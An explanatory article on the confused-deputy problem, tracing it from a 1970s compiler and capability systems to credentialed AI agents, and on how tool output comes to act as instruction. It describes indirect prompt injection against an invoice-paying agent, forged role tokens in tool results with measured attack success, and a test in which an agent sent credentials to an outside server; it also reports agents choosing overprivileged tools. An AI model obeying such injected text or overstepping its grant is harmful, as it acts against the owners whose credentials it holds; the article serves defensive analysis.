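# The confused-authority problem in AI agents that hold credentials

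## What is a confused deputy?

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that ends up using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The damage happens even though nobody steals a password and every permission check passes, correctly by its own rules.

The problem dates from the shared computers of the 1970s, and AI agents have revived it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an operation, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Many agents hold credentials, which are keys, tokens or logged-in sessions that make another system accept a request as authorised. An agent that reads its owner's email and can move its owner's money may act on text written by a stranger. A principal is the person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action happens and whose permissions should govern it. Confused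 authority is an agent's failure to tell which principal, if any, an instruction it acts on comes from. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the simpler case of shared computers.

### The compiler at Tymshare

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a story that Hardy called nearly true, with inessential details changed. About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file for it to write debugging output to.

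The staff then changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. The compiler needed extra permission to write there when an ordinary customer ran it, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory. The company also kept its billing file, BILL, in SYSX.

A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

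It is hard to say which line of code was wrong. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked output that people had good reasons to send there. Refusing SYSX in particular could have blocked someone with proper access to it, and the name did not exist when the programmer wrote that code. A special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and the staff would have had to change the compiler each time they added one. Hardy says the code was correct when it was written and became wrong on the day the staff attached the license. To catch the mistake, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and he adds that even then it is not clear what to do.

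The access check passed because it tested only whether the compiler could write to the file. While running, the compiler had authority from both the customer who had started it and the license. It should have used the license to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it asked to open a file.

Tymshare first tried to fix the problem with a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then ask to open BILL on the customer's authority, and the request would fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of authority that didn't involve files. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Loosening it made some safe program unsafe, while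 each new restriction broke a program that people relied on.

A narrower license would not have been enough either. If the staff had let the compiler write to no file in SYSX except STAT, BILL would have been safe. But Hardy notes in a parenthesis that a customer could still have supplied the name STAT and wrecked the statistics. Limiting a deputy's authority to exactly what it needs does not protect the resources it must still be able to change.

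### Access lists and capabilities

Tymshare's system used access control lists, or ACLs. An ACL is attached to a resource and records who may do what to it. When a request arrives, the system looks up the requester on the list.

Such systems usually run on ambient authority, which is permission that applies to everything a program does rather than to a particular request. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises but does not select. Its example is the Unix call for opening a file. The calling program gives a file name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the right person walks up. On a home computer, a word processor can save your letter because you have the right to change that file, and for the same reason it could erase your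 other files or send them to a criminal's server (Habitat Chronicles, 2017).

Textbooks still cover the flaw because current systems still have it. In the university lecture *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2025) shows Hardy's case on Unix with a modern compiler. The compiler runs with the permissions of an administrators' group so that it can append to a log file. Alice, who is not in the group, names the log file as the destination for her compiled program, and the compiler destroys the log.

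In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. A Unix file descriptor, the handle a program receives once a file is open, is similar. A program with that handle can use the file without knowing its name.

Capabilities would prevent the overwrite in Hardy's case. The staff give the compiler a capability for STAT, which it uses to write statistics. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a second capability, for the file that should receive that output. To destroy the billing file, the customer would have to supply a capability for BILL, which the customer does not have. Typing the file's name is not enough to open it in this design. STAT is also safe, even though the compiler holds a capability for it, because the debugging code uses only the capability the customer supplied.

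Hardy had worried that a system built this way would fill its storage with capabilities. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than comparable ACL systems because one mechanism replaced many. Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, which made the capability system KeyKOS, so he was reporting on his own company's product.

### Are the two systems equivalent?

People who learn about ACLs and capabilities often come away thinking that they are the same information, filed differently. The reason is a table called the access matrix, which for Hardy's case looks like this:

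| | STAT | BILL | Customer's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | none | none | write |
| Compiler, run by that customer | write | write | write |

Each column of the table is an access control list and each row is a list of capabilities, so the two systems look interchangeable.

Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. They argue that the table is only a snapshot, which leaves out the rules for changing permissions and the way a program refers to a resource. An ACL is stored with the resource and lists the users who may access it, so a program needs a separate way to refer to the resource, such as a file name. A person can supply a file name without having any right to the file. A capability both identifies the resource and carries the permission to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no ACL system can have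 it.

A capability system can also assign rights more finely than an ACL, giving each running program its own set. An ACL has to name the parties it lists, so administrators keep those parties few and stable. In practice they are user accounts, and the system treats every program a user runs as that user.

The paper ranks the remedies for confused deputies. Making a program select an authority for each request helps because the program can then keep track of what each authority is for, but a careless program can still try every authority it holds until one works. If nobody can name a resource without also holding the right to it, the common attack, in which someone names a resource they have no right to access, cannot occur.

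In a 2015 mailing-list post, *Do capabilities work?*, one reader admired the paper but found it a polemic whose comparison cheats a bit, because it answers complaints about capabilities by pointing to extensions of the capability model. The paper's central claim has held up better than this criticism might suggest. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) defined a very small programming language with two alternative sets of rules, and proved that the access-control rules allow every run that the capability rules allow and some that the capability rules forbid.

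The same paper defines a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for each item the attacker wants to overwrite, the attacker either has no influence on the final value or could have written that value directly. By this standard, capabilities stop an attacker who hands the deputy a reference to the wrong file, as in Hardy's case, but not one who influences *what* the deputy writes where it already has the right to write. A web server that copies a visitor's input into a protected database is exposed to this second kind of attack. Capabilities alone do prevent every attack if programs are restricted in certain ways, but Rajani and colleagues say these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

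People who build capability systems make a similar concession. In *Confused deputy*, Alan Karp (2026) asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that the vulnerability cannot be expressed in a capability system. William Leslie replied that it is easy to express if the deputy keeps its capabilities in a table and lets the client pick one by name. Mark Miller, first author of the 2003 paper, said that the guarantee holds when a deputy uses capabilities for all designation, and that many normal deputies will not do this. He also remarked that the attack, despite its name, has nothing to do with confusing the deputy. That is certainly true of the compiler, which did what its code specified.

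### When a third party joins

Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) applies the argument to the web. It states that the ACL model cannot make correct access decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed for a correct decision is lost between messages. With two parties, whoever sends the request is also the one who wants the result, but when a deputy sits between them, the resource can base its decision only on the deputy's identity.

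The browser is Close's main example in *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay for the Waterken project. A browser works for its user and holds the cookies that prove the user has logged in, but it also follows the instructions of whatever web page is open. In an attack called cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to the user's bank. The browser automatically attaches the bank's cookies, so the bank receives a valid login with a request its customer never made. Banks usually defend against this by putting an unguessable secret in their own forms and rejecting requests that lack it. Close sees the secret as embodying the authority to make the request, so the sender must present that authority explicitly, which the hostile page cannot do.

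*ACLs don't* was rejected from the 2009 Oakland security conference, according to Close's page for the paper, and HP Labs issued a version as a technical report. In December 2009, a standards discussion considered a proposed kind of browser request that would carry no automatic credentials. One participant objected that programmers would wrap it in a library that added a security token to every request, which would bring ambient authority back. Close (2009) agreed that bad application design could undo the benefit. The draft that Close defended advised making each permission specific, such as permission to delete one particular resource, and avoiding permission to delete whatever a request mentions.

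*Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019) turned the three-party case into a test. Alice calls Bob's service and names Carol's service as an argument. If Bob cannot call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, the design has the vulnerability. Karp expected people to answer that Bob could log in as Alice, but thought this grossly excessive because it would give Bob far more authority than the task needs.

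### Agents and their credentials

An AI agent is also a deputy. Before producing each output, the model reads a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) called the context window. At the start, this typically holds the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and adds the tool result, such as an email, a web page or a database row, to the context window. The model reads the longer sequence, and the loop continues until it stops calling tools.

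The credential usually sits in that surrounding software, which attaches it to the outgoing request, so the model never needs to see it. This helps keep the credential secret. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues warn in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that language-model agents cannot be trusted to keep a secret from someone who asks cleverly enough. But the model still decides when the software uses the credential and for what.

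An agent can hold a good deal of authority. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) describes Meta's Business Agent as closing sales, taking payments and connecting to a company's shop and customer-service systems. The article raises the concern that an agent could refund the wrong party or edit a customer record through legitimate operations that it was authorised to perform.

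Such an agent is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no direct access to the model places instructions in content the model will read. The content arrives as a tool result, and the model may follow the instructions as though they came from its user.

The code of Hardy's compiler fixed its job in advance, so a hostile customer could redirect one output by supplying a file name but could not give the compiler a different job. The confusion was over which of two authorities applied to that name. An agent works out its job from text as it runs, so a stranger's text can change the operation, the steps that follow and the purpose of the whole run. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to summarise the week's customer messages, and one message contains an instruction to issue a refund. If the agent complies, it carries out an operation the owner never requested, rather than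 the requested operation on the wrong target. Researchers dispute whether this still counts as a confused deputy, and some have tried to apply capabilities to agents. A capability can determine which account the money leaves, but the agent still has to judge whether the owner wanted the refund, using the same text that contains the stranger's instruction.

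## What changes when a model instead of fixed code chooses the calls?

Suppose a company's suppliers send their invoices by email and a small service pays them. A programmer has written three calls into it. The service reads the next invoice in the mailbox and extracts the supplier number, the invoice number and the amount. It looks up the supplier in the company's records, which contain the bank account to pay. Then it queues a payment to that account. If the supplier isn't in the records, or if the amount is above a limit, it stops and leaves the invoice for a clerk.

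A dishonest supplier can still bill for goods that never arrived, and the service will queue the payment if the amount is under the limit. But the service can't change a bank account in the supplier records or email the supplier list to a stranger, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so, because the programmer wrote no such calls. A system's call graph is the set of calls it can make, with the order and conditions in which it makes them. This service's call graph is small, and it was complete before the first invoice arrived.

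Now the company gives the job to an agent with twelve tools. Four are for mail (search, read, send, delete), four for supplier records (search, read, create, update) and four for payments (list, queue, amend, cancel). The agent's owner asks it to pay the invoices that came in yesterday.

The model calls the mail search, and the surrounding software adds the list of messages to the context window. The model opens the first invoice, looks up the supplier and queues the payment, in the same order as the old service. The second invoice has a note that it replaces an earlier one with the wrong total. No programmer wrote a branch for this case, but the model lists the queued payments, finds the earlier one still waiting, cancels it and queues the new amount. A sensible clerk would do the same, and this is much of the reason to want an agent. But the agent has just cancelled a payment because of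 a sentence written by somebody outside the company. The third email may be a notice that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent could act on that too, because it has a tool for updating the supplier's account.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the same loop in general terms and stresses that nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance. The model produces it while processing a context that includes untrusted text. Muruaga adds that agents commonly hand subtasks to other agents, so authority must pass along a chain of programs.

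### Counting the paths

The invoice agent can call any of its twelve tools at each step, so six calls allow 12^6 = 2,985,984 different sequences. Each payment also has an account and an amount, and each outgoing email has a recipient and free text, so the number of distinct runs has no practical limit. The old service has three paths, which a reviewer can go through in an afternoon: it pays, it finds no supplier, or it finds the amount too high.

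Twelve tools is a realistic figure. Muruaga counts 13 in the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing agents under attack, and 32 in the office-work part. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark built by hand, averages about 33 tools and seven steps per task. An agent that chooses among 33 tools for each of seven calls has about 43 billion possible sequences.

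These numbers exaggerate the practical difficulty, because most of the sequences are nonsense that no agent would produce. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. On a scale where 1 means that two runs called the same tools in the same order, the average similarity was 0.87. Arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69, which fell to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous. Most of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as different wording in a search query. However, the models are now old, and the runs did not include any attacks.

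Defenders can use an agent's regular behaviour to spot suspicious actions. Sequeira and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent-Sentry* that nobody has a full list of what an agent can do, because it can combine its tools in every possible way, but that an agent deployed for a particular purpose shows recurring patterns. For example, an email agent can forward a message and then delete it, but that sequence is rather suspicious. The Agent-Sentry system learns the normal patterns from earlier runs and checks new actions against them. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections while allowing about 95% of legitimate runs.

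A record of what the agent usually does is useful, but it doesn't let the reviewer list everything the agent will ever do, as they could with the old service. An attacker is trying to cause an unusual run, which the record may not include.

### Permissions for a task nobody has named yet

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Those permissions are easy to work out for the invoice service. It needs to read one mailbox, read the supplier records and add payments to the queue. It doesn't need to delete mail or update bank accounts, so the company doesn't give it permission to do either.

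The agent's job depends on what its owner asks for. It may pay invoices one day, chase a missing credit note the next, and later update the addresses of suppliers who have moved. If the company grants permissions once, they have to cover all of these tasks, so on any given day the agent has more permissions than it needs.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a worked example with GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. A coding assistant logs in with a broad access token and gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, that work in every repository its user can reach. The user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. This takes two read-only tools, so a token restricted to reading that repository would have been enough. But the next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

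Ordinary systems also tend to have more permissions than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more than they needed. But an agent's excess permissions are easier to reach. If the invoice service had an unnecessary right to update bank accounts, an attacker would have to break into the service to use it, because none of its code uses that right. With an agent, the update tool is on the list the model chooses from at every step.

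The company could start with narrow permissions and have the agent ask for more, but people tend to approve such requests. The same paper reports a vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Agents also don't reliably choose the tool with less privilege. In a test with 544 scenarios, six of eleven agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

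Even knowing the task in advance doesn't always determine which permissions to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For roughly 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and calendars, there was more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions, and these sets always authorised different operations. For Google the share was 3.2%. When a task has more than one such set, someone has to decide which extra operations are less dangerous.

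The principle can also be applied at more than one level. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five. For the invoice agent, they would be which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen, which account and amount are in the call, how much of the supplier record comes back to the model, and how much authority any helper agent receives. The programmer of the old service settled nearly all of this by writing the three calls.

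### What a conventional threat model takes for granted

A threat model states what a system's designers want to protect and from whom, which parts they trust, and where that trust ends. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, describe the method that Microsoft developed for producing one. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram of the system, with its processes, its data stores, the flows between them, and the people and outside systems at the edges. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where trusted parts meet untrusted ones. Then the analyst goes through the diagram element by element, looking for six kinds of threat whose initials spell STRIDE. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) pairs each threat with the security property that it violates. Applied to the invoice service, the pairs look like this:

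| Threat | Property at stake | Example in the invoice service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger sends an invoice in a supplier's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a bank account in the supplier records |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A clerk approves a payment and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the supplier list |
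| Denial of service | Availability | Junk mail fills the mailbox before the payment run |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A person who may only submit invoices manages to approve them |

Hernan and colleagues apply the method to an imaginary company that collects accounting files from its sales staff and analyses them on a server. They admit that components that are each safe from a threat may not be safe when combined, and that nobody can prove they will be. Still, the method gives designers an orderly way to look for threats, and it relies on some assumptions that hold well for software like the invoice service.

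When fixed code chooses the calls, an analyst can know the paths in advance. In February 2026 Microsoft wrote on its security blog that traditional threat modelling developed around deterministic software with known code paths, and that AI systems break many of its assumptions. An analyst can still diagram the invoice agent accurately, with an arrow to each of its tools, but the diagram doesn't show the order of the calls or the conditions under which they happen.

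Conventional analysis also assumes that data does not choose the control flow. Designers knew there were exceptions. Hernan and colleagues, for example, list SQL injection, in which a visitor's input runs as a database command, among the attacks their imaginary system must withstand. They could treat it as a flaw in how the system handles a particular input. The invoice agent has no equivalent flaw, because choosing the next call based on what it has just read is also how it handled the corrected invoice.

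Another assumption is that an authenticated caller is the source of the request. The payment system checks the agent's credential and treats a valid one as proof that the company wants the payment. Cross-site request forgery had already made this assumption unsafe for browsers. With an agent, the payment system receives the same valid call whether the owner or a supplier's email prompted the payment.

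Finally, the analyst expects permissions to match a function. The invoice service's short list of permissions nearly describes its purpose, so a request to delete mail immediately looks wrong. The agent's list covers everything that anyone might ask it to do, so an unwanted call can look normal.

When a model chooses the calls, untrusted text can also affect flows inside a trust boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, drew eight trust boundaries, treated flows that crossed them as possible attack paths, and assumed that flows within them were secure. Hernan and colleagues had earlier advised spending less effort on internal flows without ignoring them. A supplier's email crosses the boundary once, when the agent opens it. Its text then stays in the context window and can influence calls to the records and the payment queue, which many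 diagrams would show as internal flows.

There is a little evidence on how well threat modelling works in practice. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three methods that researchers had adapted for AI to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and produces market reports. The method closest to STRIDE did not identify prompt injection, while the other two found it in all four of the AI-assisted processes examined. None of the three identified excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more power to act than it should have. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which findings matched which category of risk. The missed prompt injection is still notable, because it is one of the most obvious risks for a system that reads email from strangers.

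The old method can still help. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applied STRIDE to the software that runs agents. It split tampering into two categories because attacker-controlled data crosses one boundary where outside text enters the prompt and another where the model's output reaches the component that carries out tool calls. A check at one boundary does not protect the other. An analyst who drew both boundaries around the model in the invoice agent would at least be looking for tampering in the right places.

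### Four differences from microservices

A microservice, such as the invoice service, is a small program that does one job and talks to others over a network. Agents use much of the same machinery, including containers, credentials and network calls. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, argues that agent security is still a different problem from cloud security and gives four structural reasons.

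Forough and colleagues argue mainly that data can manipulate the part of an agent that makes decisions. Developers write a microservice's logic as deterministic code and keep it separate from the data it processes. An agent's language model chooses which tools to call based on its context, so a malicious document can redirect it without touching an authentication check. Forough and colleagues say that prompt injection has no meaningful analogue in traditional microservices, and that you cannot "sign your way out" of a malicious instruction in ordinary language. The second claim seems right, but the first is too strong because SQL injection is a similar attack, although developers can prevent it by keeping the input out of the command.

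They also argue that an agent's authorisation is implicit. A microservice accepts specified operations from callers with specified credentials, whereas what an agent may do depends on the system prompt, the user's request and the conversation so far, all in natural language. However, the payment system still checks credentials and refuses any operation that the agent's account doesn't allow. The implicit part is which of the permitted operations the owner wants, and this is what went wrong in the examples above.

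Agents also accumulate state. Forough and colleagues contrast agents, which build up conversation histories, document collections and stored memories, with microservices, which are largely stateless or move between well-defined states. Their main example is LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in which data left in a graphics processor's memory let one customer reconstruct another's conversation. That vulnerability leaks secrets but has little to do with whose instructions an agent follows. A more relevant case would be an agent that saves a supplier's remark about new bank details and reads it back months later, when nothing in its context shows where the remark came from.

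The last difference arises when agents delegate to other agents. In a well-designed chain of microservices, each call has a credential limited to what the caller may do. Agents instead pass on the user's intention as text, which any agent along the way can misread or alter, and Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism that proves the final action stayed within what the user authorised. Their picture of microservices is again rather idealised, since many ordinary deputies pass on requests with far too much authority.

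### Interpreters, workflow engines and fixed graphs

The obvious objection is that computers have for decades let data determine what programs do. A browser runs the scripts on whatever page it opens, a database server carries out the queries it receives, and a spreadsheet can contain macros. An interpreter exists to read text and carry it out as instructions. On this view, an agent is an interpreter for English that holds a payment credential, and people already know to limit what an interpreter can reach when it runs untrusted code.

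This is a good objection to treating agents as wholly unprecedented, but the comparison fails in one respect. Software can use a programming language's grammar to separate commands from quoted data before anything runs. English has no grammar that lets the invoice agent do the same, and the supplier's note about the corrected invoice was both information and a request.

Workflow engines, which run steps in an order set by a developer, are a closer comparison. Data can determine which branch comes next, as the amount does in the invoice service, but the developer has listed the branches. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) notes that classical engines such as Airflow follow a deterministic policy and a fixed version of the plan, and that their individual steps are also deterministic. When a step contains a language model, its output can vary between runs, and the step can fail through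 faulty reasoning.

Many developers, however, put models inside a fixed graph. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which models do the work at individual steps and the graph determines which step comes next. Since the developer fixes the graph beforehand, software can extract it from the source code and check it before the agent runs.

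The workflow graph does need checking. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 popular frameworks and classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how steps are connected or in a step's declared behaviour. In one incident, two steps kept passing work back to each other with no exit, and a run that should have cost less than $50 cost $47,000. Only about a quarter of the bugs were visible from the shape of the graph. On a test set of 135 faulty workflows, the team's analyser found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. A comparable check is impossible for the free-running invoice agent because it has no graph to extract.

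Such a check can guarantee only so much. *Agentproof* (2026), another tool for verifying these graphs, proves properties of the layout, not of what the model writes, and its guarantees no longer hold if the framework changes the graph during a run. Suppose the company lets a model extract the supplier number and the amount from each invoice, and leaves the lookup and the payment to ordinary code. A malicious invoice can no longer cause an email or a change of bank account, but it may still cause the model to extract the wrong amount. Rajani and colleagues found the same gap in capabilities, which limit where a deputy can write but not what it writes there. If a step in the graph contains an agent with all twelve tools, the graph offers little protection.

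Confining an agent also prevents it from doing some of its work. Li and colleagues measured this on the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, which they designed to require the agent to change its plan along the way. Without any defence, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed between 52 and 60% of the tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 10%. CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program and holds the agent to it, stopped every attack but left all four models unable to complete any tasks. With a simpler defence, which removes every tool that seems unnecessary at the start, the models completed between 2 and 8%. With DRIFT, which also begins with a plan but can approve departures from it, the three stronger models completed 30 to 37%.

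The zero reflects these tasks more than office work in general. By the same researchers' count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in the older AgentDojo benchmark require replanning, and CaMeL does well there. The models are also several generations old, and a better one might foresee more of the steps it will need. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted the 60 AgentDyn tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. The request leaves open what action to take in 12 tasks, only the details in 30, and neither in 18. So a developer who knew the work well could perhaps write a graph that handled many of them. That would take effort, though. *AutoDojo* did not test CaMeL on these tasks because doing so would have required writing extensive policies for each group of them.

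Some designs fall between fixed code and a model that chooses every call. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studies graphs in which an agent may return to any earlier subtask. It treats the choice of graph as a trade-off between flexibility, cost and reliability, and finds that a simpler graph is sometimes better. A simpler graph is probably better for paying invoices, since most need only the three original calls. The corrected invoice, credit notes, part-payments and real changes to a supplier's bank then go back to the clerk, unless a programmer adds branches for them.

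## How does text returned by a tool come to act as an instruction?

The sender of the third email in the invoice agent's mailbox writes that a supplier has changed banks and asks the company to update the account before paying. The owner asked the agent only to pay yesterday's invoices. The agent may still make the change, which takes only a few steps after it reads the email.

### From an email to a tool call

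When the model calls the mail-reading tool, the surrounding software fetches the email about a bank account and appends its text, as a string, to the conversation record under the role "tool". Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide for developers who run open models, shows the same loop with a question about the weather in Paris and notes that the returned content is always a string, even when it is only a temperature.

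The software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The model takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so the software flattens the list using a chat template, which is a set of formatting rules. The template adds role tags, which mark each message as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat is still a sequence of tokens, which a chat model continues like any other language model of its kind.

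When the notice arrives, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, descriptions of the twelve tools, the owner's request, the first two invoices with the calls they led to, and the notice. If its tokens are x₁ to xₙ, the model computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), a probability for every possible next token given all the earlier ones. The software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats until a tool call or answer is complete. The supplier's words enter this calculation in the same way as the owner's.

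The notice makes the model more likely to write a call that updates the supplier's record, because it names the supplier, gives a new account number and includes a request for the update, and one of the tools described earlier in the sequence can update supplier records. If the model writes that call, the software attaches the credential and executes the call. A legitimate invoice affects calls in the same way, since the total printed on it determines the amount in the payment call. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that legitimate evidence also affects a model's behaviour, so the model can't identify hostile text by checking whether the text affected its behaviour.

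Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this problem early, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. In one demonstration, a mock search engine built on GPT-4 read an instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article and followed it to a second set of instructions elsewhere.

### What role tags guarantee

Role tags are a convention that a model learns from training on formatted conversations. Hugging Face's guide to templates shows two chat models trained from the same base model with different tags, and warns that either would perform far worse with the wrong tags.

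If the tags were ordinary text, anyone who could write to the agent could type one and appear to start a new message from the user. Developers try to prevent this with reserved tokens (also called special or control tokens), which are entries in the model's vocabulary that only the template should insert. If an email contains the characters of such a tag, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, should break them into several ordinary tokens.

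When the software keeps reserved tokens out of tool results, the context window contains everything needed to find the source of each message. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, give a simple rule for finding it: go back to the most recent reserved token and read the role name after it. They show that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, needs only two layers to follow this rule. But a trained model won't necessarily follow it, and the software doesn't always keep reserved tokens out.

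Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM, a common program for running models, turns a marker's characters inside a tool result into the real reserved token. They used this to measure how much of a forged marker's effect comes from the token and how much from its visible text. Edelman and colleagues write that reserved tokens can never appear in message content, which is the intention but is not true of vLLM.

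In one experiment, researchers prepared two versions of each prompt with exactly the same characters. The forged markers reached the model as reserved tokens in one version and as ordinary tokens in the other. Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens adds between 7 and 33 tokens, so the researchers also split some ordinary words in the reserved-token version to make the lengths equal. They used cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark with simulated tool responses, and counted an attack as successful when the model's next output called the attacker's tool.

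In the cases where that tool did direct harm, Llama-3.1-8B called it 97.8% of the time with reserved tokens and 39.7% without them. Across Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the gap ranged from 39 to 66 percentage points for direct harm and data theft. On Qwen3-8B it was only 8 points for direct harm and close to zero for data theft, because that model recognised the forged message from its text. Suppressing the model's written reasoning widened the gap for direct harm to 50 points, apparently because the model had been using that reasoning to work out from the text that a new message had begun.

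Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat a reserved token as a sign of a new speaker because, in training on conversations, it appears only where a real message begins or ends. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. When the team replaced only the vectors at the forged markers with the vector of a different reserved token, the attack stayed at or near full strength. Reserved tokens also gave the attacker an advantage on complete tasks in AgentDojo, of 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Qwen3-32B.

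A standard tokenizer option treats reserved tokens in outside text as ordinary text, but only if the model's configuration declares them as special. The 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face use 67 distinct configurations, and 33 of these, covering 255 of the models, leave out tokens that mark tool calls or tool results. Even where the option worked, an attacker who tried over a hundred alternative spellings of the tokens came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the original success rate. These findings concern open models that a company runs itself, as Zhan and colleagues did not test hosted services that accept only text.

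### How a model tells who is speaking

The bank notice contains no forged markers and is correctly tagged "tool". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal states of several models to see whether a correct tag determines whom the model treats as the speaker. They concluded that models mostly infer the speaker from how the text sounds.

Ye and colleagues measured this with probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's hidden state at one token (the numbers the model has computed there) and estimate which role the token belongs to. For each model, they wrapped 250 passages of web text in each of five tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), producing 1,250 sequences with about 1.28 million tokens. The words were identical under every tag, and the team controlled for their position, so the probe could learn only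 what the tag did to the hidden state. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be hard to interpret, because text with a user tag also sounds like a user.

The probe gives each token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the user-role probability "Userness" and the reasoning-role probability "CoTness" (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

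They first applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. When the team wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the probe still scored the reasoning as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to text that sounded like reasoning. Tags and style therefore seem to change the hidden state in similar ways.

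That was one conversation with one model, but a larger test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations and measured how four models represented the users' messages, first with user tags and then with tool tags. A user's message in tool tags resembles an email that addresses the agent as its owner would.

| Model | Userness with user tags | Userness with tool tags | Tool score with tool tags |
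|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the tag determined the role, text in tool tags would have Userness near zero and a tool score near 100%. The models have about 20 to 120 billion parameters. The probes need access to hidden states, so the study has no probe readings for closed commercial models.

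To test whether the probe's reading was related to behaviour, Ye and colleagues gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b a web page to summarise that contained a hidden command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The command always had the same wording, but 212 templates framed it differently, some attributing it to the user, some to a tool, and some to nobody. The researchers sorted 1,000 attempts into bands by the probe's Userness reading for the command. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest band and 70% in the highest.

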